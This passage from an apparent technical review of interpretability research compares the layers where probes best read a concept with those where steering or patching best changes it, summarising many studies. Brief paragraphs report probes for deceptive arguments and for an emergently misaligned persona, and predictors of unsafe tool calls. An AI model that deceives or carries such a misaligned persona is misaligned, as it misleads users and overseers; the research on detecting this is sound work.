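Patching gave different results. Ma and Rui replaced the vector at the line break with one from a poem with a different rhyme. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, this had almost no effect at any layer. Replacing the vector at "fright" worked at every layer, so these models seem to take the rhyme from that word when they generate the next rhyme. Only Gemma-3-27B used the information at the line break. From around layer 30 of 62, patching "fright" lost most of its effect, while patching the line break began to work. At layer 33, patching the line break produced the other poem's rhyme in 63 percent of attempts.

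Five attention heads in layers 28 and 30 carried most of this information to the line break. The result comes from only five pairs of prompts, but steering vectors gave the same pattern in the three large models. A probe alone would have found a "plan" in all three. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) also reports that steering features for a planned word works better in larger models.

Other studies examine a model's decision to call a tool, such as a search engine or a calculator. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) used Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, which write out their reasoning before they answer. Before the model had written any reasoning, probes at layer 20 predicted with an AUROC above 0.9 whether it would call a tool. Steering with a difference of means reversed the decision in 7 to 79 percent of cases, depending on the model and the test. In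 one case, the user asked for a song, but the only available tool set the volume. The unsteered model wrote that it couldn't play music, while the steered one set the volume to 100.

The probe may partly be detecting properties of the task rather than the model's intent. A good model usually won't call a tool if the prompt offers no suitable one, so a probe could predict that from information about the available tools alone. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) controls for this by changing only the verb of the request. In Qwen3-8B, the verb determined whether the model called a tool, and patching traced the decision to the last position of the prompt.

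The signal for whether a model will call a tool is present in many layers but tends to be clearest past the middle. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) could predict tool calls from most layers, and most accurately from late ones. *PRISM* (2026) looked for the layer that best predicts an unsafe tool call in three models with 8 to 9 billion parameters. That layer was about 59 percent of the way through Qwen3.5-9B, 65 percent through Ministral-3-8B and 84 percent through Llama-3.1-8B.

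Deception and misbehaviour seem closer to what people mean by a model's aims. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect deceptive arguments in models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Accuracy was close to chance in the early layers, highest in the middle and slightly lower near the end. But the deceptive arguments defended wrong answers to factual questions, so the probes may have detected the error rather than an aim to mislead.

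*Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) studied models that further training had caused to misbehave. Their harmful behaviour was most readable at around layers 32 to 48, which the paper describes as the middle of the models. Their self-assessments were almost equally readable from layer 8 onward. A signal that appears so early and then barely changes could again reflect wording.

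There is little evidence about aims that last beyond the next few actions. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that probes predicted an agent's next action from its activations 66 percent of the time. For a sequence of five actions, the best probe was right only 7 percent of the time. These figures compare probes of different complexity and activations from before and after the agent's reasoning. They don't compare layers, so they don't show at what depth to look for a longer plan.

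## Is the layer where a concept is easiest to read also the best one to change it?

A common way to choose a steering layer is to train a probe at every layer and intervene where the probe is most accurate. This assumes that the layer where a concept is easiest to read is also the best place to change it. In the small Qwen model in Kwon's study, however, the layer where the sender's intent was most readable was a poor place to change the reply. Several other studies compare reading and changing layer by layer, and their results depend on what they count as reading and what they try to change.

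### Locating a fact and editing it

Researchers ran into this problem earlier in fact editing, which changes a model's weights to make it give a new answer, such as a different city for the Eiffel Tower. To decide where to edit, they used causal tracing, a form of activation patching. It disrupts the subject's name in the prompt, restores the original activations one place at a time, and records where this brings back the right answer. The place with the largest effect seemed like the natural one to edit.

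*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), by Hase and colleagues, found that causal tracing did not predict the best layer to edit. The paper attributes the opposite impression to the many studies that had located a fact or concept, edited the model there, and taken the change in behaviour as confirmation. A successful edit at one location does not show that edits work better where the localization is stronger, that the location is necessary, or that no other location would work better. Researchers have to edit other locations too to test these claims.

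The same logic applies to steering. A vector that works at the layer where a probe reads the concept best might work twice as well five layers earlier, and someone who tries only one layer won't find out. Causal tracing also gives better evidence than a probe about which layer to change, because it shows that an activation affects the answer. Still, editing weights is a different intervention from adding a vector, so the fact-editing result is a reason for caution about steering but does not test it.

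### Emotions in three multimodal models

In *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the layer where a concept is easiest to read is also the best one for steering. They used three models that accept text, images and sound: Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, Phi-4-Multimodal and MiniCPM-o-4.5. The concepts were anger, calm, fear, joy and sadness, with 25 examples of each in each medium.

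To find the layer where emotion is easiest to read, they trained probes on the recordings or the images and tested them on the texts. This is a more demanding test than ordinary probing because the probes had to recognise emotions in a medium they weren't trained on. In the Qwen model, accuracy reached about 56 percent, against 20 percent for guessing.

For steering, they took the difference between the mean activations for emotional and neutral examples and removed the two directions along which all the examples varied most. They scaled the result to 12 percent of the activation vector's length and added it to that vector. A separate classifier estimated the probability that the model's text expressed the emotion. The steering effect is the rise in that probability, so an effect of 0.5 means a rise of 50 percentage points.

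| Model | Best-reading layer (relative depth) | Best-steering layer (relative depth) | Correlation of the two curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 27 (1.00) | 20 (0.74) | 0.45 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 25 (0.81) | 15 (0.48) | 0.55 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 10 (0.29) | 19 (0.54) | 0.36 |

The best layer for reading a concept could be at almost any depth, while the best layer for steering it was between 48% and 74% of the way through the model in all three models. In Qwen and Phi-4, the best reading layer came after the best steering layer. In MiniCPM it came before, so a simple correction such as steering a few layers earlier than the best reading layer would have failed there.

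Wang and colleagues call the steering band an architectural invariant, but three peaks are weak evidence for that claim. In the Qwen model the band covers eight of 28 layers, and three depths picked at random would fall within a band that wide about 17 percent of the time. MiniCPM also hardly responded to steering. When the researchers steered it towards joy at four layers at once, the effect was 0.022, with a 95 percent interval from −0.064 to 0.122. Its peak is therefore poor evidence about where steering works best, and the best layers of the other two models are a quarter of the depth apart.

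Reading accuracy was still a partial guide to where steering worked best. The researchers had decided in advance that either of two results would count as a separation between reading and steering: a correlation below 0.30 across layers, or peaks at least five layers apart. The peaks were that far apart in all three models, but no model's correlation was below 0.30, so layers where the emotion was easier to read tended to steer somewhat better. In Qwen, the probe had already reached 95 percent of its top accuracy by layer 20, the best layer for steering. Choosing the earliest layer with nearly the best accuracy, rather than the layer with the highest accuracy, would have picked the right one.

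### What the 26-fold figure compares

The paper's headline result is that steering in the right place is about 26 times stronger than steering at the layer where the concept is easiest to read. The experiment steered Qwen2.5-Omni-7B towards joy on 30 neutral prompts.

| Layers steered | Rise in probability of joy | 95% interval | Same push in a random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 14, 18 and 22 together | +0.549 | +0.393 to +0.693 | −0.098 |
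| 18 alone | +0.152 | −0.004 to +0.313 | −0.067 |
| 27 alone | +0.021 | −0.078 to +0.128 | +0.019 |

The figure of 26 is 0.549 divided by 0.021. It compares pushing at four layers together with pushing at a single layer at the very end of the model, so it combines the effect of depth with the effect of pushing at more layers. With one layer on each side, the ratio is about seven. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that position matters more than the number of layers. But pushing at the four layers has 3.6 times the effect of pushing at layer 18 alone, and both single-layer intervals include zero. Wang and colleagues did not report a push at four late layers together, which would have separated the two explanations.

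The ratio is also unstable because its denominator, the effect at layer 27, is so close to zero. If the true effect there were at the upper end of its interval, the four layers together would be only about four times as strong as layer 27.

The full sweep is better evidence. The researchers steered at each of the 28 layers separately, for three emotions at two strengths, and generated 16,800 texts. The effect peaked at layer 18 for joy (0.194), layer 17 for anger (0.079) and layer 20 for sadness (0.040). Effects were near zero in the first six layers and the last three. This is reasonable evidence that, in this model, steering for joy works better at a layer past the middle than at the last layer. The effects for anger and sadness are small, and at the lower strength sadness had a second peak at layer 5.

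The last layer is also a special case, because only the output map follows it. The Qwen result may reflect how weak steering is there more than a general property of readable layers.

Wang and colleagues explain the pattern with the logit lens. Up to layer 22, the word for the emotion ranked around ten-thousandth among the candidate tokens, and at layer 23 it jumped to first or second place. They suggest that steering works best once the emotion has formed but before the model has committed to particular words. They express this as

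$$\mathrm{steer}(\ell) \propto \max(0,\ \mathrm{probe}(\ell) - \theta) \times \max(0,\ L_{\max} - \ell - \tau)$$

The first factor requires a probe to read the concept with accuracy above $\theta$. The second requires more than $\tau$ layers to remain before the last layer, $L_{\max}$. The formula correctly gave layer 20 for Qwen, and it gave layer 16 for Phi-4, where the measured peak was 15. For MiniCPM it gave layer 10 instead of 19. The researchers fitted $\theta$ and $\tau$ separately to each model, using two adjustable numbers to predict one layer, so the two successes only weakly support the idea.

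### When the reading curve is almost flat

The layer where a concept is easiest to read is informative only if the concept is noticeably harder to read at nearby layers. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) measured reading and steering at ten depths in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. The concepts were truthfulness, sentiment, and whether the model could answer a question. For each concept and model, the best probe's AUROC varied by at most 0.04 from three eighths of the depth upward.

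They tested difference-of-means steering for truthfulness and sentiment. For truthfulness, they measured how much steering widened the gap between the log-probabilities of the true answer and the most likely false one. For sentiment, they gave the model the start of a review followed by "Overall, the experience was" and measured the shift in log-odds from eight negative words to eight positive ones. The table shows some of their results for the Llama model, which has 32 layers.

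| Layer | Truthfulness: probe AUROC | Truthfulness: steering effect | Sentiment: probe AUROC | Sentiment: steering effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.886 | −0.016 | 0.915 | 0.071 |
| 10 | 0.946 | 0.455 | 0.971 | 0.300 |
| 14 | 0.960 | 0.333 | 0.980 | 0.849 |
| 16 | 0.959 | 0.194 | 0.977 | 1.109 |
| 20 | 0.948 | 0.065 | 0.970 | 1.097 |
| 28 | 0.937 | 0.011 | 0.964 | 1.135 |

The probe curves for truthfulness and sentiment have almost the same shape and both peak at layer 14, but the steering curves are very different. Steering for truthfulness was strongest at layer 10 and had almost no effect by layer 28, where a probe could still detect truthfulness with an AUROC of 0.937. Steering for sentiment stayed at full strength through the end of the layer range. A rule based only on the probe results could not have predicted this difference.

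In the other two models, the effect of steering for truthfulness also peaked near the middle and then faded. The effect of steering for sentiment kept rising with depth in Qwen but peaked halfway through Gemma.

Sadeghi and Becker matched the side effects of steering within each layer but not across layers, so comparisons between layers need some care. They measured the side effect as the change in next-token predictions on unrelated text. In Llama's truthfulness runs, the permitted side effect was about 15 times larger at layer 28 than at layer 4. This makes the decline in truthfulness at late layers more convincing, since steering there disturbed the model more and still achieved less, but it makes the strength of sentiment steering at late layers harder to interpret.

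### The best probe may point the wrong way

The direction matters as well as the layer. Suppose true and false statements differ along one direction, but both also vary a lot along it for other reasons, such as topic. A probe does better if its direction tilts away from that noisy one. This reason to tilt doesn't apply to steering, which is meant to move the activation from one group towards the other.

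Sadeghi and Becker studied this with a family of directions that runs from a probe to the difference of means:

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1}\,\Delta\mu$$

Here $\Delta\mu$ is the difference of means, $\Sigma_W$ describes how the activations vary within each group, and $I$ is the identity matrix. As $\lambda$ grows, the direction moves from a probe that corrects strongly for that variation towards the difference of means. About 44% of the way through the model, the best direction for reading a concept was closer to the probe end than the best direction for steering it, for both concepts in all three models. The same held in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept.

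For truthfulness, the best probe direction steered 21 to 64 percent as strongly as the difference of means. For sentiment, the two steered about equally well, and a direction between them was 27 to 56 percent stronger than the difference of means. That advantage shrank in Qwen and disappeared in the other two models when the researchers used the same texts for reading and steering. The contrast between reading and steering was clearest in Gemma, where the difference of means for truthfulness steered the model even though it was almost useless as a probe, with an AUROC of 0.596.

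If steering fails at the layer where a concept is easiest to read, the cause may be the choice of layer, or the probe's direction may be wrong even if the layer is suitable.

### Readable speakers, unchanged errors

Comparing the two peaks leaves out the other layers. A fuller test is whether steering generally works better at layers where the concept is easier to read. Bourrel, Issam and Spanakis (2026) ran this test in *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* on three speech recognisers, Whisper-medium, HuBERT-large and Wav2Vec2-large. These turn recordings into text, so they are not the kind of language model discussed so far, but each processes sound with a stack of 24 transformer layers.

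The recognisers made more mistakes for some groups of speakers than for others. The researchers steered the activations for a group with more errors towards those for a group with fewer, for example from teenagers towards people in their forties, and counted the errors again. Then they ranked the layers by probe accuracy and by the benefit of steering, and correlated the two rankings.

For the speaker's sex in Whisper, the correlation was 0.004 with a difference-of-means direction and −0.29 with a probe direction. The probe was most accurate at layer 9, while steering helped most at layer 23. For age in HuBERT, the correlation was 0.64 with a difference-of-means direction, and the layer where the probe was most accurate was only one away from the layer where steering helped most. On a second collection of recordings, the correlation for age was 0.51 with a probe direction.

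Some of this inconsistency is probably noise. Across 22 follow-up runs, no intervention reduced the error rate by as much as 0.7 percentage points, and ranking layers by such small benefits is unreliable. The error rate is also an indirect measure of whether an intervention changed the concept, because a recogniser can represent a speaker's sex clearly without that representation causing its errors.

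An intervention can change how a model represents a concept with little effect on its behaviour. In one run, Bourrel and colleagues shifted Wav2Vec2's layer 4 activations for recordings of men towards those for recordings of women. The share of the men's recordings that a probe at the next layer classified as female rose from 8 percent to nearly 100 percent, but the model's error rate went from 36.76 to 36.88 percent, a difference well within the noise. Probing again after an intervention can confirm that the activations moved, but finding out whether the behaviour changed requires checking the output.

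### Patches that work later than probes

Steering can fail because the direction is poor, but patching needs no direction. In sentences like "John promised Mary to leave", a probe could often identify who was leaving when the model answered wrongly. Lu and colleagues used patching on these sentences. They copied the vectors at the two names and the verb from one sentence into another and checked whether a wrong answer became right. To correct for the effect of disruption alone, they also patched from unsuitable donor sentences and subtracted that success rate.

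| Model | Best-reading layer | Best-patching layer | Net success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, base | 7 | 9 | +0.24 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, base | 18 | 18–20 | +0.21 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, instruction-tuned | 16 | 26 | +0.37 |
| Qwen3-14B, instruction-tuned | 17 | 27 | +0.19 |

Patching worked best at or near the layer where the concept was easiest to read in the two base models, but ten layers later in the two instruction-tuned models, which had further training to follow requests. Lu and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning leaves the concept readable at the same layer but moves the form that the model can use to produce its output to later layers.

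The shift is less certain in the 14B model. Patching had similar effects from layer 22 to layer 27, and one version of the probe was more than 90 percent accurate from layer 12 to layer 25. These ranges overlap, so the ten-layer gap comes partly from picking a single layer from each. The model also answered 19 of the 24 "promised" questions correctly without patching, which left only five errors to correct.

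In the small instruction-tuned model, the net success rate rises more sharply, from −0.05 at layer 20 to +0.37 at layer 26. For the easier "told" sentences, patches at layers 22 to 24 backfired, with a rate of −0.35, but the rate was +0.35 at layer 26. However, the small models' probes had largely learned which verb goes with which answer. When Lu and colleagues tested probes on verbs missing from their training examples, accuracy on "promised" sentences fell by at least 30 percentage points in every model except the 14B one. Layer 16 may therefore be where the verb is easy to read, and layer 26 where the identity of the person leaving affects the reply.

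The researchers also tried to steer the small instruction-tuned model at the layer where the concept was easiest to read, using both a probe direction and a difference-of-means direction. None of the model's 18 wrong answers on the "promised" questions changed at any steering strength. They built these directions only for that layer, so the failure could be due to the layer or to trying to capture a grammatical relation with one direction.

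Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, found a similar gap in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a 28-layer model that they had trained to play noughts and crosses. At a middle layer, a probe predicted with perfect accuracy whose turn it was and how far the game had progressed. The researchers then copied the activation at the answer position from one board to the other in 100 pairs of similar boards with different best moves.

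At layer 25, the patched model chose the other board's best move in 66 of 100 cases, compared with 10 without a patch and 12 with a patch from an unrelated board. The same patch had no effect at layers 13, 17 or 21. Steering a middle layer along the direction for whose turn it was also left the move unchanged, although random pushes of the same size disrupted it.

Nagar and Tan conclude that the late layers turn the board into a move. However, they patched only the answer position, and most of the information about the board starts out at earlier positions. That information may not have reached the answer position by layer 21, in which case patching at the squares themselves could have worked in the middle layers. The calendar prompts described earlier showed this pattern. A very late patch at the answer position also predictably copies the answer, because little computation remains that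 could alter it. The best layer to patch therefore depends on the position in the text, and it need not be the best layer for adding a steering vector.

### A kind of readability that does predict steering

Billa proposes a stricter measure than the accuracy of a trained probe. It asks whether the model's own output map can already read the right answer from a layer. This is the logit lens, scored over a set of $N$ prompts:

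$$A_{\mathrm{lin}}(\ell) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\!\left[\arg\max_v \big(W_U \cdot \mathrm{LayerNorm}(h_\ell^{(i)})\big)_v = t_i\right]$$

Here $t_i$ is the correct next token for prompt $i$, and the bracket equals 1 if that token gets the highest score and 0 otherwise. $A_{\mathrm{lin}}$ is the main part of what Billa calls the Linear Accessibility Profile. The profile also includes the accuracy of a small trained network that adjusts the vector before it enters the output map, and a measure of how strongly the later layers amplify random disturbances.

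There is a good reason to expect $A_{\mathrm{lin}}$ to predict steering. If $C$ stands for the model's last steps, the normalisation and the output map, then adding a direction $d$ has roughly this effect on the token scores:

$$C(h_\ell + d) \approx C(h_\ell) + C(d)$$

Pushing the model towards "Paris" works if $C(d)$ gives "Paris" a high score. When the answers can already be decoded at a layer with the output map, the difference in mean activations between prompts with different answers is likely to point towards the right tokens.

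Billa tested this on concepts with two options, such as Europe or Asia, metal or wood, and hot or cold, using similar prompts and balanced groups for each. The main comparison covered 23 or 24 concepts in each of five models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. The correlation between a concept's highest $A_{\mathrm{lin}}$ and its largest steering effect was 0.86 to 0.91. Across layers within one concept, the correlation between the two measures ranged from 0.63 to 0.92.

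Ordinary probes were much worse at identifying the best layer to steer. On Gemma-2-2B, a trained linear probe was more than 93 percent accurate at every layer, including the first, although steering at early layers did nothing. For sequences such as "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday,", steering at the probe's best layer raised the probability of the target token by 0.004, while steering at the layer with the highest $A_{\mathrm{lin}}$ raised it by 0.350, the largest increase at any layer.

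The comparison between the output map and the small trained network leads to three regimes:

| Small trained network finds the answer | Output map finds the answer | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | No steering method works |
| Yes | No | A difference of means fails, but a nonlinear method might work |
| Yes | Yes | A difference of means works |

For three of Billa's five types of prompt, the middle of the model falls in the second row. In Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, the small network found more than half of the answers by layer 11 for sequences, geography and arithmetic, while the output map found none up to layer 15. For analogies and for changes to a word, such as plurals, the small network did not pass half until layers 19 and 20, when the output map was also finding some of the answers. Billa then tried to steer prompts about London towards "Paris". Steering at layer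 13, the middle layer, did not change the model's text, but at layer 22 the model continued "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France". In the 16-layer OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, steering had no effect at layer 8 but worked at layer 13.

The correlations are high partly because many of the concepts had an $A_{\mathrm{lin}}$ near zero and did not respond to steering. Including these concepts raises the correlation without showing that the measure can rank the ones that do respond. Among concepts with an $A_{\mathrm{lin}}$ above 0.1, the correlation was only 0.50 to 0.52 in Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-2-2B, though it stayed at 0.84 to 0.93 in the other three models. These correlations are based on 9 to 14 concepts per model.

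The measure can also be wrong about a single concept. For "even" and "odd", $A_{\mathrm{lin}}$ reached 0.27 in Gemma-2-2B, but steering hardly worked, because the difference of means did not point towards either word.

Depth explains part of $A_{\mathrm{lin}}$'s success at choosing layers. Both $A_{\mathrm{lin}}$ and the steering effect rise towards the end of the model, and the correlation between them across five types of prompt fell to 0.51 after Billa controlled for depth. On Gemma-2-2B, always steering at the second-to-last layer gave the same result as using $A_{\mathrm{lin}}$ for three of the five types and came close for a fourth. For geography, it achieved 0.066, against 0.084 with $A_{\mathrm{lin}}$. But the 0.084 depended on excluding the last layer, which $A_{\mathrm{lin}}$ would otherwise have selected and where steering had almost no effect. $A_{\mathrm{lin}}$ is therefore more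 convincing as a test of whether a concept can be steered than as a precise way to find the layer.

### One token or a whole reply

Billa's results favour intervening in the last quarter of the model, while the experiments on emotion and truthfulness favour earlier layers. The conflict is clearest in layers where the logit lens still fails. Wang and colleagues steered a Qwen model most effectively at layers 18 to 20, where the word for the emotion was still far down the list of candidates. In Llama-3.1-8B, Billa found that the output map could not read the single-token answers in the first 70 to 80 percent of the layers. Yet Sadeghi and Becker, using a difference of means, steered the instruction-tuned version towards truthful answers most effectively at layer 10 of 32. Steering at such layers should fail under Billa's second regime, although nobody measured $A_{\mathrm{lin}}$ for truthfulness.

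A likely reason is that the experiments test different kinds of change. Turning "London" into "Paris" requires raising the score of one token at one position. Near the end of the model, the difference of means already points towards that token, and few layers remain to alter the intervention's effect.

A true answer may begin with "No", a name or a number, depending on the question, so a push that raises the same tokens every time is of little use for making answers truthful. A push in a middle layer can change something more general, which the remaining layers turn into different words for different questions. Attention in those layers can also carry the change to later positions. A push after the last layer can affect later text only through the token it helps choose.

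Sadeghi and Becker's results fit this explanation. Steering for truthfulness, which they scored over all the tokens of an answer, weakened in the later layers. Steering for sentiment, which they scored on only the next word, stayed strong in Llama and grew stronger in Qwen. But the two tests differ in concept as well as length, so they can't confirm the explanation. A better experiment would steer one concept at every layer and score both the next word and a complete reply.

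Other results show that the division is not strict. Kwon scored complete replies, yet the best layer in the smallest Qwen model was more than three quarters of the way up. Refusal also shapes a whole reply. In Billa's test on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the refusal direction separated harmful from harmless prompts well at layers 8 to 15 of 16, and steering worked throughout that range. The separation along the steering direction had a correlation of 0.945 with the steering effect, but Billa measured that effect at only eight layers. Steering did almost nothing at four early layers, so the correlation mainly reflects the difference between those layers and the rest.

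## What happens to a change after it is made at one layer?

A vector added at layer 10 of a 32-layer model passes through 22 more layers before it affects the next token. Those layers can amplify the change, alter its direction or cancel it, depending on the layer where the vector is added and the direction it points. This helps explain why a concept that probes detect equally well at two layers can be much easier to steer at one of them.

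### A first-order account

For a small change, a matrix can describe what the later layers do. Suppose an engineer adds a small vector $d$ to the residual stream after layer $\ell$. The next layer passes $d$ on and adds its own response, which is roughly a matrix $B_{\ell+1}$ times $d$. The change is now $(I + B_{\ell+1})\,d$, where $I$ is the identity matrix, and every later layer transforms it in the same way. Multiplying these steps gives the Jacobian of the remaining layers, $J_\ell$, and the effect on the token scores:

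$$J_\ell = (I+B_L)\cdots(I+B_{\ell+1}), \qquad \Delta\mathrm{logits} \approx W J_\ell\, d$$

Here $W$ is the output map, including the final rescaling. This $J_\ell$ is computed for one prompt, whereas the J-lens averages such matrices over many passages.

Small effects at each layer compound. If each of 20 remaining layers shrinks the change by 10 percent, 12 percent of it reaches the end. If each layer enlarges it by 10 percent, it ends up 6.7 times as large.

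An example with two coordinates shows why a good probe direction can be a poor steering direction. Suppose sentences with and without some trait differ on average by (0.2, 3). If both coordinates are equally noisy, a probe will rely on the second, where the two groups are 15 times further apart. Now suppose the later layers multiply the first coordinate by 1.5 and the second by 0.02, and the output adds the results:

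$$\Delta y = 1.5\,d_1 + 0.02\,d_2$$

| Push of length 1 | $d$ | Change in output |
|---|---|---|
| Along the first coordinate | (1, 0) | 1.5 |
| Along the second coordinate | (0, 1) | 0.02 |
| Along the difference of means | (0.07, 1.00) | 0.12 |

Pushing along the first coordinate is 75 times as effective as pushing along the second, even though the probe uses the second. The difference of means works better than the second coordinate alone only because it contains a little of the first.

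The natural difference in output between the two groups is 0.2 × 1.5 + 3 × 0.02 = 0.36. To produce it, an engineer could move the first coordinate by 0.24 or the second by 18. A move of 18 is six times the distance between the groups, and would probably give the later layers a vector unlike any in training.

The multipliers 1.5 and 0.02 apply to only one layer. At another layer, the groups could be just as far apart, but the multipliers produced by the remaining layers could be quite different. A probe's accuracy can therefore stay the same across layers while the steering effect rises or falls, as happened for truthfulness and sentiment in Llama-3.1-8B.

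### How well does the linear picture work?

Nettasinghe and Joseph (2026), in *As Language Models Scale, Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge*, tested this account on three GPT-2 models with ten classification tasks, including sentiment, toxicity and irony. For each layer $k$, they computed a difference-of-means direction $v_k$ and estimated how a small push along it would travel through the later layers. To keep the calculation manageable, they compressed the vectors to 32 dimensions. Without that compression, the predicted effect is

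$$g_k \approx v_L^{\top} J_k\, v_k$$

where $v_L$ is the direction for the same concept at the last layer. They then made the pushes in the full model and compared the results.

In GPT-2-large, the rank correlation between predicted and measured effects across layers was 0.99 or 1.00 in every plotted task. The average correlation was lower in the smaller models, at 0.77 in GPT-2 and 0.81 in GPT-2-medium. The best depth varied with the task. For some tasks the effect kept growing almost to the last layer, and for others it stayed high across many middle and late layers.

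These results support the linear account only for small changes. The main experiments used pushes of length 0.1, and the largest were 0.5. Nettasinghe and Joseph measured how far the last layer's vector moved along the concept direction, and that movement may not change what the model writes.

They also compared ways of reaching the same effect by adding up the squared pushes each one required. Pushing only at the last layer often required a sum about ten times as large as the best schedule over all layers, and pushing only at one early layer often required far more. Part of this gap comes from squaring the pushes, which favors spreading them out. If all 36 layers of GPT-2-large responded equally, pushing at a single layer would require a sum 36 times as large as spreading the push evenly. A ratio of ten at the last layer therefore means that this layer responded better than average, while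 a ratio in the hundreds at an early layer does indicate a weak response.

For larger pushes, *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) gives an exact expression. If the engineer adds $\alpha v$ at layer $\ell$, the final vector is

$$h_L(\alpha) = h_\ell + \alpha v + R(\alpha)$$

where $R(\alpha)$ is the sum of everything the later layers add when the push is present. Compared with the unsteered run, the final vector has changed by $\alpha v + R(\alpha) - R(0)$. The linear account assumes that $R(\alpha) - R(0)$ grows in proportion to $\alpha$. With a strong push it may not, so doubling the strength need not double the effect.

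The linear account also covers only one pass through the model. Once steering changes an output token, that token becomes part of the input for the next pass, and the original matrix no longer describes what follows.

The exact expression also shows that the added vector $\alpha v$ remains in the sum up to the last layer. If its effect seems to vanish, later layers may have written something that cancels it, the rest of the residual stream may have grown large relative to it, or the effect may have moved to a direction the researcher is not measuring.

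### Why the same push is weaker at a later layer

In most current models, attention and the feed-forward network each rescale the residual stream's vector to a standard length before using it. The effect of a change on them therefore depends on its size relative to the vector it is added to, which usually gets longer with depth. Over the layers examined in *Intrinsic Structure* (2026), the vector's length grew by a factor of 4.3 in GPT-2 small, 1.5 in Gemma-2-2B and 4.4 in Qwen3-8B-Base.

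Suppose the vector grows by a factor of 4.3, from length 50 at an early layer to 215 at a late one. A push of length 10 at right angles turns the early vector by about 11 degrees and the late one by less than 3, so a sweep that uses the same push at both layers compares a strong intervention with a weak one. To compare layers fairly, the engineer has to scale the push to the typical vector length at each layer, as Kwon did for the sender's intent and Wang and colleagues did for emotions.

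Nettasinghe and Joseph used changes of the same absolute length at every layer, which gave early layers a relatively stronger push. This makes their poor results at early layers more convincing.

A raw difference of means may partly correct for the growth in vector length, because the gap between two averages tends to widen as the vectors get longer. Scaling the difference to length 1 removes that correction.

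Two changes of equal relative size can still have different effects. *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026) compared changes that turned the vectors with changes that only altered their length, with both moving the vectors by a distance of 5.0. By the last layer, that distance had grown to 123.8 for the changes in direction and 38.9 for the changes in length. The rescaling absorbs part of a change in length but keeps a change in direction. A steering vector usually changes both, in proportions that can differ between layers.

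Growth in the residual stream's length also dilutes early changes. The push of length 10 starts at 20 percent of the vector's length and ends at less than 5 percent, unless later layers amplify it. But the same growth makes it harder for later layers to undo a change, because they must write larger vectors to turn the residual stream by the same angle. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) attributes the weak contribution of late layers in general to this need for larger vectors. A push at a late layer therefore has to be larger to have an effect, but the layers after it counteract it less.

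### Early changes that disappear

Some layers tend to remove what is already in the residual stream. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) compared what each layer of Llama 3.1 70B writes with the vector it reads, using ten school mathematics problems. Through much of the first half of the model, the two pointed partly in opposite directions, which the researchers interpret as erasing. Around the middle this reversed, and the layers began to strengthen what was there. A vector added early would therefore pass through more of the erasing layers than one added later. However, the comparison covers the residual stream as a whole, so these layers might not erase a particular steering vector.

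In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) found that a steering effect disappeared before it reached the output. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct short stories and asked it after each sentence how happy, sad or frightening the story was on a scale from 0 to 10. Probes predicted these ratings accurately from the activations at layer 9. But when the researchers steered at a single layer with a probe's weights, the ratings did not change. Probes detected the push towards happiness at the layer where it was made, but no longer detected it a few layers later. When the researchers steered at layers 7 to 14 together, the effect lasted to the output.

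They attribute the disappearance to later layers correcting the intervention. The two-coordinate example suggests a simpler explanation. Later layers may hardly use the probe's direction, and each later probe reads along its own direction, so the added vector could still be present without those probes detecting it. Comparing what the later layers write with and without the added vector would show whether they cancel it. Steering at eight layers also adds more in total unless the vector added at each layer is smaller, so some of the improvement may come from the larger total.

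Steering with a difference of means worked at a single layer in the same model, so the choice of direction clearly mattered. The difference of means also changed the other emotions less than the probe's weights did, although its largest effect on the intended emotion was smaller. The finding is a reason for caution about single-layer steering with probe weights, but it does not show that single-layer steering fails in general.

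There is clearer evidence of correction in diffusion language models, which start from a row of masked tokens and reveal them over several rounds. Rulli, Fontanari and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Clocks*, found that the activations of two such models, LLaDA and Dream, indicate how much of the text is already visible. To make the model process the text as if it were at a different stage, they swapped the average activation for the current stage, $\mu_t$, for that of another stage, $\mu_{\hat{t}}$:

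$$\tilde{h} = h - \mu_t + \mu_{\hat{t}}$$

After a swap at layer 6 of LLaDA, the probes' estimates drifted back towards the true stage, and by the final layers most were nearly the same as without the swap. Only extreme swaps, such as making a text look completely revealed, left a lasting difference. Swaps in early layers affected the output little more than random changes did, and swaps near the final layers affected it most. In LLaDA, swaps at layer 29 of 32 raised or lowered the model's confidence in its predictions, as expected.

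In this case, the later layers can get the correct value from the masked tokens, which are still in the input. The same may apply to ordinary models. Later layers can probably overwrite a change more easily if it contradicts something the prompt plainly shows, such as its language, than if it affects something the prompt leaves open, such as the tone of the reply.

Changes do not always fade in later layers, either. In *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026), a change made at layer 16 was still visible at layers 20, 24, 28 and 31. The strength of change that brought the activations closest to the desired pattern was also similar at all of these layers.

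### Changes that turn without losing their effect

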